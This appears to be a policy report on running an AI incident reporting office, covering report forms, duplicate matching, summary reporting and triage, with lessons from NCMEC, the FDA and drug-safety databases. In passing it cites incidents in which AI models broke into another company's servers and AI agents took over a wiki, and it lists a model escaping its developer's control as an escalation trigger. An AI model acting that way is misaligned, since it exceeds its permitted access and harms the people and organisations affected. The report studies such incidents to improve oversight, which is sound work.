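In July 2025, the *New York Times* reported that NCMEC had received 485,000 AI-related reports in six months, compared with 67,000 in all of 2024. Amazon filed 380,000 of those reports, and none of Amazon's involved an AI-generated image. But the article's headline described a flood of AI-generated images, and a press release for a Senate bill on AI training data cited the article as evidence that such material was spreading at an alarming rate. The misunderstanding lasted half a year, until Bloomberg asked Amazon about its figures.

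Pfefferkorn argues that NCMEC should have replaced the single checkbox, because it had known for at least a year that companies used it inconsistently. NCMEC answered that it was in the early stages of rebuilding its reporting system, but that even a perfect form depends on what companies choose to enter. Both points are right. Replacing the checkbox with a list of options would have kept Amazon's reports out of the count of AI-generated images, but it would not have made the reports more useful to police.

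NCMEC has since cut its count of AI-related reports for 2025 from 1.5 million to a little over 400,000, according to its *Generative AI (GAI)*. The new figure is lower than the original count for the first half of the year alone. About half of the reports in the new count still don't contain enough information to tell what role AI played.

Companies also labeled too few files. They marked about 11,000 images and videos as AI-generated between 2023 and 2025, while NCMEC staff identified more than 158,000. One vague label therefore led to a large overcount of reports and a large undercount of files, and no single correction factor could have fixed both.

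An AI incident form could easily repeat this mistake with a box labelled "AI involved". A self-driving car that hits a pedestrian, a chatbot that encourages self-harm and a fraud committed with a voice clone all involve AI, but they require different responses.

### "Junk tips" in New Mexico

Investigators made similar complaints about Meta in 2026, during New Mexico's lawsuit over harm to children on the company's platforms. The *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) of New Mexico's First Judicial District Court summarises testimony from Jonathan Talley, who commands the state's unit for internet crimes against children. Talley said that most of Meta's reports were "junk tips". About 75% of Meta's reports, a higher share than for any other platform, also required a warrant before officers could look at the contents, because nobody at Meta had reviewed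 them.

In a letter to Grassley that May, Meta (2026) had replied to similar criticism from NCMEC, saying it had made more than 100 technical improvements to its reporting since May 2024 and blaming part of the problem on NCMEC. In September 2025 the two had introduced a category for sexualised conversations without aggravating factors, which NCMEC was supposed to treat as informational. A coding error at NCMEC sent these reports straight to investigators instead. According to Meta, fixing the error in January 2026 led to about 45% fewer reports not involving abuse imagery reaching investigators.

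If that figure is right, NCMEC's faulty routing caused much of what investigators saw as careless filing. A receiving office should therefore check its own sorting before blaming the companies. But Talley testified in May, months after the fix, and the letter doesn't explain why so many reports reached the police without anyone at Meta having viewed the files.

Meta also reported some conversations because its age-estimation software classified a user who claimed to be an adult as a child. The reports didn't adequately explain the classification, so police could not persuade judges to let them request the user's records. Meta has since added an explanation, the user's profile text and at least 30 messages of conversation. It also labels cases in which only the software suggests that the user is a child. Automated reports tend to leave out the evidence behind the software's classification,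 but they need to include it so that the office can tell how strong each case is.

### Reports written by AI

Incomplete reports are at least easy to recognise. Language models have made it cheap to write a report that looks thorough and is wrong.

The maintainers of curl, a free program that transfers data over the internet, had this problem with their bug bounty, which paid people for reporting security flaws. In July 2025 Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, wrote that about a fifth of that year's submissions were AI-generated nonsense and that only about 5% of all submissions had described real flaws. The project received only around two reports a week, far fewer than the CyberTipline, but each one took three or four volunteers half an hour or more to review. At that rate, false reports took up at least 28 hours of volunteer time for every real flaw. The project stopped paying bounties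 at the end of January 2026.

Stenberg did not object to AI itself. In autumn 2025 he praised a researcher who had used AI tools to find problems in curl's code and had checked the results before sending them. The findings led to dozens of fixes. Models have since become much better at finding real flaws, so a rule against AI-written reports would now shut out many good ones.

AI companies receive no bounty for reporting incidents, so they have less reason to invent them. The risk is greater for reports from the public, which California accepts, and for companies that use a model to turn each alert into a polished report. An office can no longer treat fluent, detailed writing as a sign that someone investigated. It should require details that are easy to verify and hard to make up, such as log entries, the exact time of an event, and the name of an employee who has checked the report and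 will answer questions about it.

### Checking first or filing fast

Checking takes time, and some incidents can't wait. Suppose a company's detector flags an event. Let $q$ be the chance that the flag is correct, $k$ the cost of having an employee check it, $w$ the cost to the office of a first pass on a false report, and $D$ the harm from delaying a true report until the check is finished. Checking first is the better choice if

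$$k + qD < (1-q)\,w$$

In the example office, a first pass takes about $830 worth of time. The table is based on an invented cost to the company of $20 per check and shows how harmful the delay must be before the company should file without checking.

| Share of flags that are correct | File without checking if the delay would cost more than |
|---|---|
| 0.4% (Amazon's scans) | About $200,000 |
| 5% | About $15,400 |
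| 50% | $790 |

A company with a weak detector should therefore almost always check a flag before filing a report. A company whose flags are right half the time should file at once unless the delay is nearly harmless. If someone may be about to die, any company should file immediately and check afterwards, regardless of its detector's record. The formula leaves out the harm to people named in false reports, which is another reason to check first.

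An employee can often confirm within minutes that an alert is real, while lawyers may take a week to decide whether it meets the legal definition. Requiring the employee's check before filing adds little delay, even in urgent cases.

In the United States, companies have a legal reason to have an employee look at the file. The Fourth Amendment generally requires the government to get a warrant before searching private material. It doesn't apply to private companies acting on their own initiative, and police may look at what a company's employee has already seen. If only software has matched the file, courts disagreed as of 2024 on whether police could open it without a warrant. NCMEC has to follow the same rule as the police, so they can't avoid the question by having NCMEC open the file.

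A company that skips a brief look therefore creates much more work for a detective and a judge. In Grossman and colleagues' scenario, the detective obtains a warrant and finds the same meme as in the earlier reports. But companies have a good reason to limit human review, because it exposes staff to disturbing images.

An American AI incident office could face the same problem with reports that contain users' conversations, particularly if prosecutors later want to use them as evidence. The problem is less likely to arise when a company reports on its own tests, because those reports contain no user's private material. In either case, the office needs to know whether a person at the company has viewed the attached material.

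### Reporting in stages

Staged reporting reduces the conflict between speed and accuracy. The company sends a short notice as soon as it has confirmed the basic facts, an update when it knows more, and a final analysis once it understands the cause.

The EU's cybersecurity directive, NIS2, has companies report in stages. They send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within a month of that notification. The code of practice for general-purpose AI has similar stages. After the first report, the company sends an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, then a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

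Reporting in stages also creates more paperwork. If each of the 12,000 incidents reported to the example office produced three documents, and each document needed a first pass, the office could complete only 1,000 full reviews a year instead of 2,000.

| What companies send | Documents a year | Full reviews possible |
|---|---|---|
| One report per incident | 12,000 | 2,000 |
| First notice for all, then two follow-ups for the 2,000 incidents chosen for full review | 16,000 | 1,833 |
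| Three documents for every incident | 36,000 | 1,000 |

The middle option is best for an office with many filers. Companies would send a first notice for every incident but write a full analysis only if the office requests one. They would also have to send an update whenever they learn that an incident is more serious than they first reported, or that it never happened. An office that supervises ten frontier developers can ask for all three stages for every incident, because it might receive reports of only 120 incidents a year.

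The office should also make it easy to withdraw a report. Amazon's retractions at least corrected the record, and a company that can withdraw a mistaken report without penalty has less reason to delay filing until it is certain.

### What the existing templates contain

Three proposed templates differ mainly in how much they require at the start. They come from the European Commission, the OECD and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University. The OECD's has 29 criteria. The table is based on Sidhu and colleagues' comparison of all three.

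| | European Commission | OECD | CSET |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system | Number in the EU database, serial or batch number, software version | How people use it, how autonomous it is, whether several systems interacted | Technical documents describing the model, system and data |
| The cause | What went wrong and the likely cause, with the root cause left to the final report | Direct or contributing cause, with categories such as misuse, human error and overreliance | Detailed categories from the outset |
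| The harm | Type and severity | Type and severity | Also how often it occurs and whether anyone can remedy it |
| The people affected | Users | Many groups, including children, businesses and trade unions | Affected individuals and organisations |

The Commission's approach is the most practical for a first notice. A company can rarely name the root cause of an AI failure within days, and if it has to choose from a list of causes, it may choose whichever sounds least damaging. The OECD and CSET categories are better suited to a final report, where they would let researchers compare incidents across companies. The Commission's open questions also have a weakness, because without guidance, a question such as "What is the likely cause?" may produce uninformative answers, as Sidhu and colleagues warn.

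Two of the Commission's choices fit AI poorly. Serial and batch numbers suit a medical device, but many AI products run on a model that another company hosts and updates. If that model is at fault, the office needs its name and version to find the other products at risk. The focus on users is also too narrow, because the victim may not be a user of the system, as when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's servers.

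Every template has problems with dates. The Commission's template has fields for when an incident started, when it ended and when the company detected it, but "ended" could refer to the day the company fixed the system or the day the harm stopped. Sidhu and colleagues mention that a form can handle uncertainty simply by having the company mark each date as known, estimated or unknown.

### A minimum first notice for AI incidents

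A first notice needs only the information that affects what the office does in the first few days. The form proposed here has eleven fields, and each supports a particular decision.

| Field | Decision it supports |
|---|---|
| Name and phone number of an employee who can answer questions at any hour | Whom to call |
| Product, underlying model and version | Whether to warn other companies that use the same model |
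| What happened, in at most 150 words | Whether the report needs a full review |
| Worst harm so far, from a fixed list | Which legal deadline applies and how urgent the report is |
| Whether the harm is continuing or could spread | Whether to act today |
| Countries or states affected | Which authority should handle it |
| When it began and when the company found out, each marked known, estimated or unknown | Whether the company reported on time and which records to preserve |
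| What role the AI system played, from a fixed list | Which specialist should read the report |
| How the company found out, and whether an employee has checked the evidence | How far to trust the report, and whether the office may need a warrant to open attachments |
| What the company has done so far, including saving its logs | Whether to order it to stop, fix or preserve something |
| Who else knows, including victims, police and other regulators | Whether to warn someone immediately |

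The model name and the dates will also help analysts match reports of the same incident. The list of roles should have separate options for a system that caused harm, one that a person misused, one that an attacker targeted, and one that only detected someone else's wrongdoing. It should also have an option for material found in training data.

Fixed lists speed up the first pass because software can sort the reports by urgency and place before anyone reads them. If that cut the first pass from 15 minutes to 10, the example office would save 1,000 hours a year, enough for about 167 more full reviews. The short description is still necessary because the form's designers can't anticipate new kinds of failure. In 2024, few people would have thought to include an option for AI agents taking over an abandoned wiki.

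Every list needs an "unknown" option, separate from "none". If a company has to enter the number of people injured and doesn't know it, it may enter zero, and the office will conclude that nobody was hurt. Boostport's software correctly distinguishes a field that contains zero from one left blank.

The form leaves out the root cause, the exact number of victims and the model's technical documents. These matter for the final analysis, but none would change what the office does on the first day, and gathering them would delay the notice. Adding fields because the information might be useful later would take every filer more time, and companies in a hurry tend to fill in long forms badly.

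OpenAI could probably have completed this form within hours of confirming the Hugging Face break-in. It would have known which models were involved, that they had reached another company's servers and whether it had shut them down. The office would have learned from the last field whether Hugging Face already knew. For its scans, Amazon would have entered "found in training data" as the role, with no location and no employee check. Software could have put all 1,098,047 reports in a separate queue on arrival, and the office could have called Amazon in the first week.

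If a report of a minor incident is incomplete, the office's software can refuse it until the company fills in the missing fields. The software should never refuse a report of a death or a continuing danger. An analyst should accept that report as it is and phone the company for the missing information.

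## Recognising duplicates and deciding what counts as one incident

Some reports an office receives will describe an incident it already knows about. Each duplicate uses a first pass, and sometimes a full review, that could have gone to another incident. Duplicates that contain identical files are the easiest to find.

The CyberTipline finds repeated files by their hashes, short codes that are always the same for identical files. According to NCMEC, only 48% of the 29.4 million images and 28% of the 26.3 million videos that companies sent in 2025 were unique. Images of one child have appeared more than 1.4 million times in submissions to NCMEC. An analyst labels a file once, noting details such as the child's estimated age and whether the file shows violence. Software then recognises the file whenever it arrives again, so staff can concentrate on new material.

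Two reports of the same image don't always describe the same crime. If two people upload the same picture of one victim, there are two suspects. A matching hash shows that the file has been seen before, but not whether the report describes a new crime.

Hashes are much less useful for written accounts of AI incidents, because changing a single character gives a text a different hash. A hospital and a software developer may describe the same misread scan without sharing a sentence. Hashes would still catch a form submitted twice, or a log file attached to two reports. Comparing the wording more loosely can match reports of different incidents, because companies that use a template or a language model may describe them in almost the same words.

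### Weighing the evidence field by field

An office can instead compare the fields on the form and estimate the probability that two reports describe the same incident. The standard method comes from a 1969 paper by the statisticians Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter. They formalised an earlier approach by Newcombe and colleagues, according to *(Almost) All of Entity Resolution* (2020). The method needs two probabilities for each field, which Splink's *The Fellegi-Sunter model*, a guide to a record-matching program, explains:

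- $m$ is the chance that the field agrees when both reports describe the same incident. It falls below 1 because people make mistakes, so it mostly measures the quality of the data.
- $u$ is the chance that the field agrees when the reports describe different incidents. It measures coincidence.

If a field agrees, the odds that the two reports match are multiplied by $m/u$. If it differs, they are multiplied by $(1-m)/(1-u)$.

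The example office's 12,000 reports form about 72 million possible pairs. If 3,600 of the reports are duplicates, each repeating one other report, then 3,600 of those pairs are matches. The starting odds that a randomly chosen pair is a match are therefore about 1 to 20,000.

In this example, two reports match on model, date and type of harm but differ on place. The values of $m$ and $u$ are invented.

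| Field | $m$ | $u$ | These two reports | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.95 | 0.2 | Agree | 4.75 |
| Date | 0.9 | 0.02 | Agree | 45 |
| Type of harm | 0.85 | 0.1 | Agree | 8.5 |
| Place | 0.8 | 0.05 | Differ | 0.21 |

$$\frac{1}{20{,}000} \times 4.75 \times 45 \times 8.5 \times 0.21 \approx \frac{1}{52}$$

Three of the four fields agree, but the odds are still about 50 to 1 against a match. Among the 72 million pairs, about 520 true duplicates would show this pattern, but so would about 27,400 unrelated pairs. If the places also agreed, the odds would be only about 3 to 2 in favor of a match.

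A deployment identifier, a number the developer gives to each customer's installation of a system, would help much more. Suppose it agrees in 90% of true pairs and in one in 10,000 unrelated ones. A match then multiplies the odds by 9,000, which turns 52 to 1 against into about 170 to 1 in favor, despite the difference in place. The identifier isn't enough by itself, because one installation can have several incidents. If the office compared no other field, a match would leave the odds at about 2 to 1 against. It would still be worth adding to the first notice, next to the model's name and version.

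The office should ignore any field that one filer left blank. If the place had been blank on one report, the odds of a match would be about 1 to 11. Counting the blank as a disagreement would make the match look almost five times less likely than it is.

Multiplying the factors assumes that the fields are independent, and in AI incidents they often aren't. Two reports about the same image generator are likely to mention the same type of harm even if the incidents are unrelated. If unrelated reports about the same model agree on the type of harm 30% of the time instead of 10%, the odds after four fields fall to about 1 to 160, and a shared identifier raises them to only 57 to 1.

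To decide which pairs of reports to link, the office can use Fellegi and Sunter's rule, which *Bayesian Estimation of Bipartite Matchings for Record Linkage* (2016) describes. Software links pairs that score above an upper threshold, keeps pairs below a lower one separate, and leaves the rest for a person to check. For any chosen error rates, this rule leaves the fewest pairs to check.

The lower threshold can greatly affect the workload. If the office set it at 1 to 100 and had no deployment identifiers, analysts would have to check all roughly 27,900 pairs with the pattern in the table, which would take more than 2,300 hours at five minutes each. Setting it at 1 to 10 would avoid this work but miss the 520 true duplicates among those pairs.

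### How well matching works for drug reports

The longest-running test of this approach on incident reports is in medicine. VigiBase, the World Health Organization's database, holds 44 million reports of side effects from 160 countries. For over a decade, the Uppsala Monitoring Centre in Sweden has used a program called vigiMatch to find duplicates in it. The older version follows Fellegi and Sunter's principles, giving more weight to a match on a rare drug than to one on paracetamol, because two unrelated reports are less likely to share the rare drug.

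In *A Scalable Predictive Modeling Approach to Duplicate Detection in Pharmacovigilance*, Barrett, Erlanson and colleagues (2026) compared this version with a new one they had developed at the same centre. The new version learns from labelled examples how much weight to give each kind of evidence, uses each country's own reporting rates, and finds dates in the written accounts.

| Version | Precision | Sensitivity (known duplicates found) |
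|---|---|---|
| Older version, drugs | 41% | 24–53% |
| New version, drugs | 54% | 40–86% |
| New version, vaccines | 92% | 80–85% |

To measure precision, researchers gave each version random pairs of reports until it had flagged 100 as duplicates, and a doctor then examined those 100. The new drug version went through 20.5 billion pairs to reach 100 flags, and 46 of them were wrong. That is about one false flag for every 450 million pairs, so the precision is low because duplicates are very rare among random pairs.

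The sensitivity figures vary because they come from several sets of confirmed duplicates, which regulators in different countries supplied. Some of those pairs have too little information in VigiBase for even a human expert to recognise them as duplicates. Experts also disagree. When two of the researchers labelled the same flagged pairs, their agreement was only moderate to substantial.

Human checkers can still miss duplicates if too many of the flags they review are false. An earlier evaluation found that vigiMatch identified some duplicates that national regulators' staff had wrongly dismissed after the regulators' own simpler rules flagged them. According to Barrett and colleagues, false positives had overwhelmed the staff.

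The older version performed badly for one African country. It flagged 42,933 pairs among 19,042 reports, and removing the supposed duplicates would have left 13,363 reports. A doctor examined 15 of the flagged pairs and found no true duplicates. Even with such a small sample, this makes it unlikely that more than about a fifth of the flags were right. The new version flagged 409 pairs and would have left 18,756 reports. Of its 15 sampled pairs, 6 were true duplicates.

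The older version made mistakes because it used worldwide reporting rates to judge whether matches were coincidental. A drug that is rare globally may be common in one country, so many unrelated reports from that country mention it. Mass treatment campaigns make this worse, because many similar patients take the same drug on the same dates. An AI office could make the same mistake with a model that few companies use overall but most banks in one country rely on. It should calculate $u$ separately for each sector or region that has enough reports.

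VigiMatch compares about a billion pairs a second on one large server, so it could compare the example office's 72 million pairs in less than a tenth of a second. A language model could then read the full accounts in the few thousand pairs most likely to be duplicates. Using it on all 72 million would be too expensive.

The example office's duplicate rate of 30% is high compared with most drug databases. *Navigating duplication in pharmacovigilance databases* (Kiguba, Isabirye and colleagues, 2024), a review of 58 publications, cites a rate of 2.5% for VigiBase between 2000 and 2010. That figure covers only the half of reports with enough information to check. Duplicates made up 5–20% of reports in the FDA's database by 2000.

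The duplicate rate can be much higher if the law requires several companies to report the same case. In early 2021, between 66% and 87% of the reports the FDA received about cases in published articles were duplicates. Drug companies have to search the medical literature and report the cases they find, so one article can produce many reports.

Kiguba and colleagues recommend giving each case a single worldwide number that nobody changes when passing the report on. An AI office could do this by issuing an incident number to the first filer, who would pass it to the other companies involved. The office should still treat a matching number as strong evidence of a duplicate rather than proof. Barrett and colleagues estimated that when one drug report cited another's number, the two were duplicates only about 76% of the time. Some of the numbers were so generic that they matched by accident.

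### One event, one fault or one victim

Even software that matches duplicate reports perfectly needs a definition of an incident. Sidhu and colleagues list how to define one among the open problems in AI incident governance. They ask whether repeats of the same failure are one incident or many, and how to count harm from one model across many people or deployments.

AI incidents are hard to count because one faulty model can affect many companies at once and several parties may report the same event. Under Article 26 of the EU AI Act, an organisation that uses a high-risk system must tell both the provider and the authority about a serious incident. The provider then has its own duty to report, and users may complain as well.

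Medical device reporting already produces duplicates. According to FDA's *MDR Data Files*, if a hospital, a distributor, a manufacturer and a voluntary reporter all report one event, the database contains four separate records. NHTSA's order on automated driving can likewise require several companies to report the same crash.

Suppose a software update makes a hospital triage system underrate chest pain. The system fails for a few hours at each of 40 hospitals and harms 200 patients in total. The developer reports each of the 40 failures, each hospital reports its own, and 25 patients complain to the office directly.

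| Unit | Count | Useful for | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report | 105 | Planning staff time | Depends on how many people report |
| Event | 40 | Deadlines and local response | Needs a rule for when one event ends |
| Fault | 1 | Deciding what to fix | Is the same for one hospital as for 40 |
| Affected person | 200 | Judging the scale of the harm | Often unknown, and zero for a break-in that injures nobody |

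The event is the best unit for counting incidents, because a filer can usually identify it from the start. The fault may be unknown until someone has investigated, and the number of victims may change for months. But the office should also record which events share a fault and how many people each event affected, so that it could count events, faults or victims as needed.

Editors at the AI Incident Database give each incident a number and file all news reports about it under that number, so a widely covered incident counts only once. They also group some later cases under the first one as variants if the system, causes and harms are much the same. This keeps the list short, but anyone who counts only the numbered incidents will miss how often a failure has recurred.

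An office that counts incidents needs a rule for when one ends. It could treat failures of the same kind in the same deployment as one incident unless more than 24 hours pass between them. Under this rule, the takeover of the German wiki would probably be a single incident, since OpenAI's agents averaged about 300 posts a day for two months. Counting each agent's actions separately would have produced thousands of incidents and done little to help anyone trying to stop them.

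Matching software can also help find shared faults. Reports from two of the 40 hospitals would agree on the model, the date and the type of harm but differ on the place, as in the worked example. The match is rightly too weak for the reports to count as one event, but a cluster of such matches suggests that the same fault may have caused all the events.

Full reviews of all 40 events would take 240 hours. Recognising that they share a fault would cut this to about 16 hours, for one full review of the fault and a 15-minute check of each of the other 39 events. The short checks are still necessary because one of the hospitals may have had an unrelated problem, such as a broken network connection, that looked the same.

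### Letting companies summarise repeated events

The office may not need a separate report each time a well-understood fault recurs. Under summary reporting, a company sends a single periodic report covering all the repeats. The FDA has used summary reporting for medical devices since the 1990s, although its first attempt failed badly.

About 15 people at the FDA had to review thousands of reports a month about device injuries and malfunctions. Larry Kessler, a former official, told Kaiser Health News in *Hidden FDA Reports Detail Harm Caused By Scores Of Medical Devices* that many were so similar that reading them one by one was "mind-numbing". The agency therefore let some manufacturers send a spreadsheet of well-known problems every three, six or twelve months instead of individual reports. Reviewers could scan it for new problems or sudden increases. Shuren, who ran the FDA's device centre,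 wrote in *Statement on agency’s efforts to increase transparency in medical device reporting* that the FDA granted 108 of these exemptions from 1997 onwards. He argued that the program had let staff concentrate on new and less understood risks.

But the spreadsheets, which contained more than six million records by 2019, did not go into MAUDE, the FDA's public database of device reports. The FDA says this was because their format was incompatible with MAUDE.

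In 2016 the public database received 84 reports of injuries or malfunctions involving surgical staplers, while the hidden one received nearly 10,000 malfunction reports. Douglas Kwazneski, a surgeon, searched the public database after a stapler locked up during an operation and found nothing about the problem. He then surveyed leading surgeons, and more than two-thirds had experienced a stapler malfunction or knew a colleague who had. Robert Califf, who led the FDA from 2016 to 2017, told Kaiser Health News that he had never heard of the hidden reporting program.

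The summaries also covered more than minor malfunctions. ICIJ's *FDA releases vast trove of hidden medical device injury and malfunction reports* describes how breast implant makers used them to report apparent injuries, which later disclosures put at more than 350,000. The rules excluded deaths, apart from certain sudden deaths in patients with older heart valves, but Kaiser Health News' *Five Things We Found In The FDA’s Hidden Device Database* counted 59 ineligible deaths. Only eight of them appeared to have been corrected in later summaries. The FDA replied that ineligible deaths made up 0.001% of the reports, but these were the events that reviewers most needed to see individually.

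The FDA ended the program in June 2019 and published the data. It began a review of stapler safety soon after the first Kaiser Health News story and later placed the devices under stricter oversight. FDA staff had been able to see the hidden reports for years, so the timing suggests that public attention, more than the data, led the agency to act.

A replacement program began in 2018. About 5,600 types of device, or 87% of the total, were eligible for it in 2019. FDA's *Medical Devices and Device-Led Combination Products; Voluntary Malfunction Summary Reporting for Manufacturers* (2024) sets out its safeguards:

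- Manufacturers must report every death and serious injury individually.
- They must also report the first case of any new type of malfunction individually.
- Individual reports become compulsory again during certain recalls, or whenever the FDA asks for them.
- Each quarterly summary covers one combination of brand, model and problem, and gives the number of events.
- If an event turns out to be more serious, the manufacturer reports it individually and subtracts it from the summary, so that the total stays the same.
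- New types of device are generally ineligible for their first two years.

The summaries are public, but critics worried that a summary of 156 events would look like a single report to anyone searching the database. The database now has separate fields for summary reports and the number of events, according to FDA's *Exemptions, Variances, and Alternative Forms of Adverse Event Reporting for Medical Devices*. Researchers can use these fields to get the right total, but counting only the records will understate the number of events.

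Most of these rules would suit AI, but two depend on products changing slowly. AI companies often replace a model within months, so a two-year waiting period would exclude nearly every current model. It is also hard to tell whether a failure is of a known type if the model has changed since the last failure. An AI office could drop the waiting period and, after every major update, require companies to report the first failure of each type individually again.

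Summary reporting would be of little use under the present AI laws. Most of the events that Article 73 of the EU AI Act and California's SB 53 cover involve death or serious harm, which the FDA's rules exclude from summaries. Summary reporting would become much more useful if legislators also required reports of lesser harms or near misses.

### Why the office should link duplicates and not delete them

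Matching software can miss a duplicate or wrongly merge two different incidents. A missed duplicate wastes some of an analyst's time, but a wrong merge can hide a serious incident because nobody reviews the second report.

The office can use the costs of these two mistakes to decide how likely a match must be before the software links reports without a human check. Suppose an analyst would recognise a missed duplicate during the first pass, so that missing it costs about $830. If the second report describes a different incident, linking it to the first hides it, and the office loses the chance to act. That loss averages $20,000 if the report has a 2% chance of being serious, the figure used for the reporting threshold. Automatic linking is then worthwhile only if the odds of a true match are better than 24 to 1, or better than 600 to 1 if the second report has a 50% chance of being serious.

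The pair with the shared deployment identifier, at 170 to 1, would qualify for automatic linking in the first case but not in the second. An office should therefore set a higher threshold for reports that mention a death or continuing harm, or have a person check every such link. Kiguba and colleagues go further and say a person should always confirm a suspected duplicate. That is sensible for a medical database that people will use for decades, but at a busy incident office the checking could take up much of the time that matching saves.

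False merges do much less damage if the office keeps every report. Kiguba and colleagues describe how drug regulators combine duplicates into one master report, which lists the reference numbers of the others. The duplicates stay in the database so that auditors can trace what happened. If the African country's 5,679 supposed duplicates were only linked, staff could separate them after discovering the error. Deleting them would have lost almost a third of the country's reports.

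An AI office has further reasons to keep duplicates. The second company to report an incident needs proof that it met its legal duty. Its account may also contradict the first, as when a hospital reports that a system failed for six hours and the developer reports one hour. A later report may also describe more serious harm. If the first report says that a patient is in hospital and the second says the patient has died, the software should send the incident back to an analyst immediately.

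Linking also lets the office count each incident once when it looks for patterns, since duplicates inflate the figures.

If the software recognised all 3,600 duplicates before anyone read them, the example office's 12,000 reports would become 8,400 distinct incidents. First passes would take 2,100 hours instead of 3,000. The 900 hours saved would allow 150 more full reviews, raising capacity from 2,000 to 2,150.

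Real software would save less. If its sensitivity were 60% and its precision 54%, similar to the new vigiMatch for drugs, it would flag 4,000 pairs, of which 2,160 would be true duplicates. The office would save 540 hours of first passes but spend about 333 hours checking the flags, at five minutes each. Capacity would rise only to about 2,034.

Avoiding repeated full reviews can matter more than saving first passes. If analysts without matching software picked 2,000 of the 12,000 reports at random, they would review about 1,900 distinct incidents. In practice they would look for serious cases, and would tend to notice both reports of a serious incident. If they always picked both and never realised that the two described the same incident, their 2,000 reviews would cover only about 1,400 incidents. With perfect linking, the office could review 2,150 distinct incidents, about one in four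 of the 8,400.

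## Ranking reports for human attention

After its software links duplicate reports, the example office has 8,400 incidents a year and time to review 2,150 of them in full. Suppose that 84 of the incidents are serious. If analysts picked 2,150 at random, they would find about 22 of the 84. If they reviewed the top 2,150 from a ranking that placed 85% of the serious incidents there, they would find 71.

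The table shows where the serious incidents might fall in such a ranking, if the scores of serious and other incidents form two overlapping bell curves.

| Rank | Incidents | Serious | Share serious |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–500 | 500 | 46 | 9.2% |
| 501–1,935 | 1,435 | 23 | 1.6% |
| 1,936–2,150 | 215 | 2 | 0.9% |
| 2,151–8,400 | 6,250 | 13 | 0.2% |

The 500 top-ranked incidents include twice as many serious ones as a random 2,150. Near the cut-off for review, fewer than 1 in 100 is serious, so an extra analyst, who could complete another 250 reviews, would find only about two more serious incidents. If the ranking improved enough to catch 90% of serious incidents, the office would find four more. The last incident reviewed also has a lower chance of being serious than the 2% assumed earlier for the reporting threshold, so an office that ranks this well could accept a wider reporting trigger.

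### A triage procedure

The example office could organise its week in five steps:

1. Software and staff pick out reports of immediate danger as they arrive, and an analyst acts on them before anyone scores them.
2. An analyst gives every other incident a 15-minute first pass.
3. The analyst scores it, with help from software.
4. Analysts fully review the 39 or so incidents with the highest scores.
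5. They also fully review four incidents picked at random from the rest.

About 168 incidents arrive each week. An incident that isn't selected for review can be ranked again the next week, and the office can close it after a month if nothing new has come in. The record should stay in the database because later reports may change its meaning.

Taking urgent cases first greatly shortens their wait and only slightly lengthens the wait for the others. When the office worked in order of arrival at 99% of capacity, cases waited an average of 99 hours for a full review to begin. If analysts always took the most urgent tenth first, those cases would wait about 1.1 hours on average and the others 110 hours, according to queueing theory. If companies marked 90% of their cases as urgent, the urgent ones would wait about nine hours.

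The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry body of AI developers, argues for keeping incident reporting separate from incident response, because a mechanism that mixes the two may be too broad to act on. This supports handling immediate danger outside the ordinary queue.

### How older systems find urgent cases

In 2025, NCMEC escalated more than 53,000 CyberTipline reports to police because they were urgent or involved a child in imminent danger. That is about 145 a day, or one report in 400. At the same rate, the example office would escalate about 30 of its 12,000 reports a year.

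Some companies flagged their own reports as urgent, NCMEC's internal alerts picked out others, and staff found more by reading chats and files. Staff could not have read everything, because a first pass through 21.3 million reports at 15 minutes each would occupy about 3,500 full-time analysts. If three such methods each caught 80% of urgent cases and their misses were independent, together they would miss fewer than 1%. In practice, their misses probably overlap more than that, for example on reports with almost no detail. The number of escalations doesn't show how many urgent reports NCMEC missed.

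For the other reports, NCMEC gives police information to help them set their own priorities. Its analysts labelled more than 14.6 million files in 2025, concentrating on new images, which may show a child who is still being abused. Police can then sort their reports in a case management tool. But the officers Stanford researchers interviewed in 2024 often could not tell similar reports apart.

British law makes some suspicious activity reports urgent. A bank that suspects a payment involves criminal money can ask the National Crime Agency for permission to proceed, and if the agency does not refuse within seven working days, the bank may make the payment. The agency must therefore handle these requests individually while the money is still in the account. Most other reports go into a database for investigators to search. When a violation needs immediate attention, such as an ongoing laundering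 scheme, American banks must telephone law enforcement at once as well as file a report. FinCEN also runs automated searches on new filings to find those its analysts should read.

The European Medicines Agency keeps a fixed list of serious conditions that medicines often cause, including acute liver failure and certain severe skin reactions. Its reviewers look at reports of these conditions even when there are too few to form a statistical signal. With a list like this, reviewers still see rare, serious cases that the scoring wrongly ranks low.

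### Which AI incidents should skip the queue

Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, offer a possible list for AI. They started with 27 candidate criteria for deciding when an incident needs an international response and reduced them to eight. Gomez and Machado, in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, explain the order in which an assessor applies them:

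1. Did an AI system help cause the incident?
2. Is the incident outside the framework's scope, as military uses may be?
3. Does it meet one of a few conditions for immediate escalation?
4. Is it part of a pattern that the assessor should judge as a whole?
5. How severe is the harm, on a scale of five levels?
6. Do countries need to coordinate to stop it spreading?
7. Could it cause irreversible harm beyond the country where it happened?
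8. If nobody was harmed, did it reveal a weakness that other developers or countries may share?

Gomez and colleagues tested ten incidents, of which five led to escalation, two to an alert and three to no action. One of the two alerts was for an exposed database containing about 1.5 million access tokens for an AI agent platform.

The third question is the most useful for the example office. The conditions include a model helping someone make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, the theft of a model's weights, and a model escaping its developer's control. These call for escalation before anyone confirms harm, because the developer often can't see what happens next.

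Gomez and colleagues also propose assuming the worst when harm may be irreversible. They divide recovery into four stages: stopping the harm, regaining control of the system, restoring its technical state and repairing the damage to society. An assessor can often judge the first stage within hours but may need years to judge the last. At each stage, the assessor starts with the worst outcome that fits the first report, then lowers the estimate as evidence arrives.

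This rule suits rare, catastrophic events. If the example office applied it to all 8,400 incidents, the vaguest reports would rank highest, because leaving out details leaves more bad outcomes possible. The office should assume the worst only for incidents on its short list, and call the companies for the missing facts.

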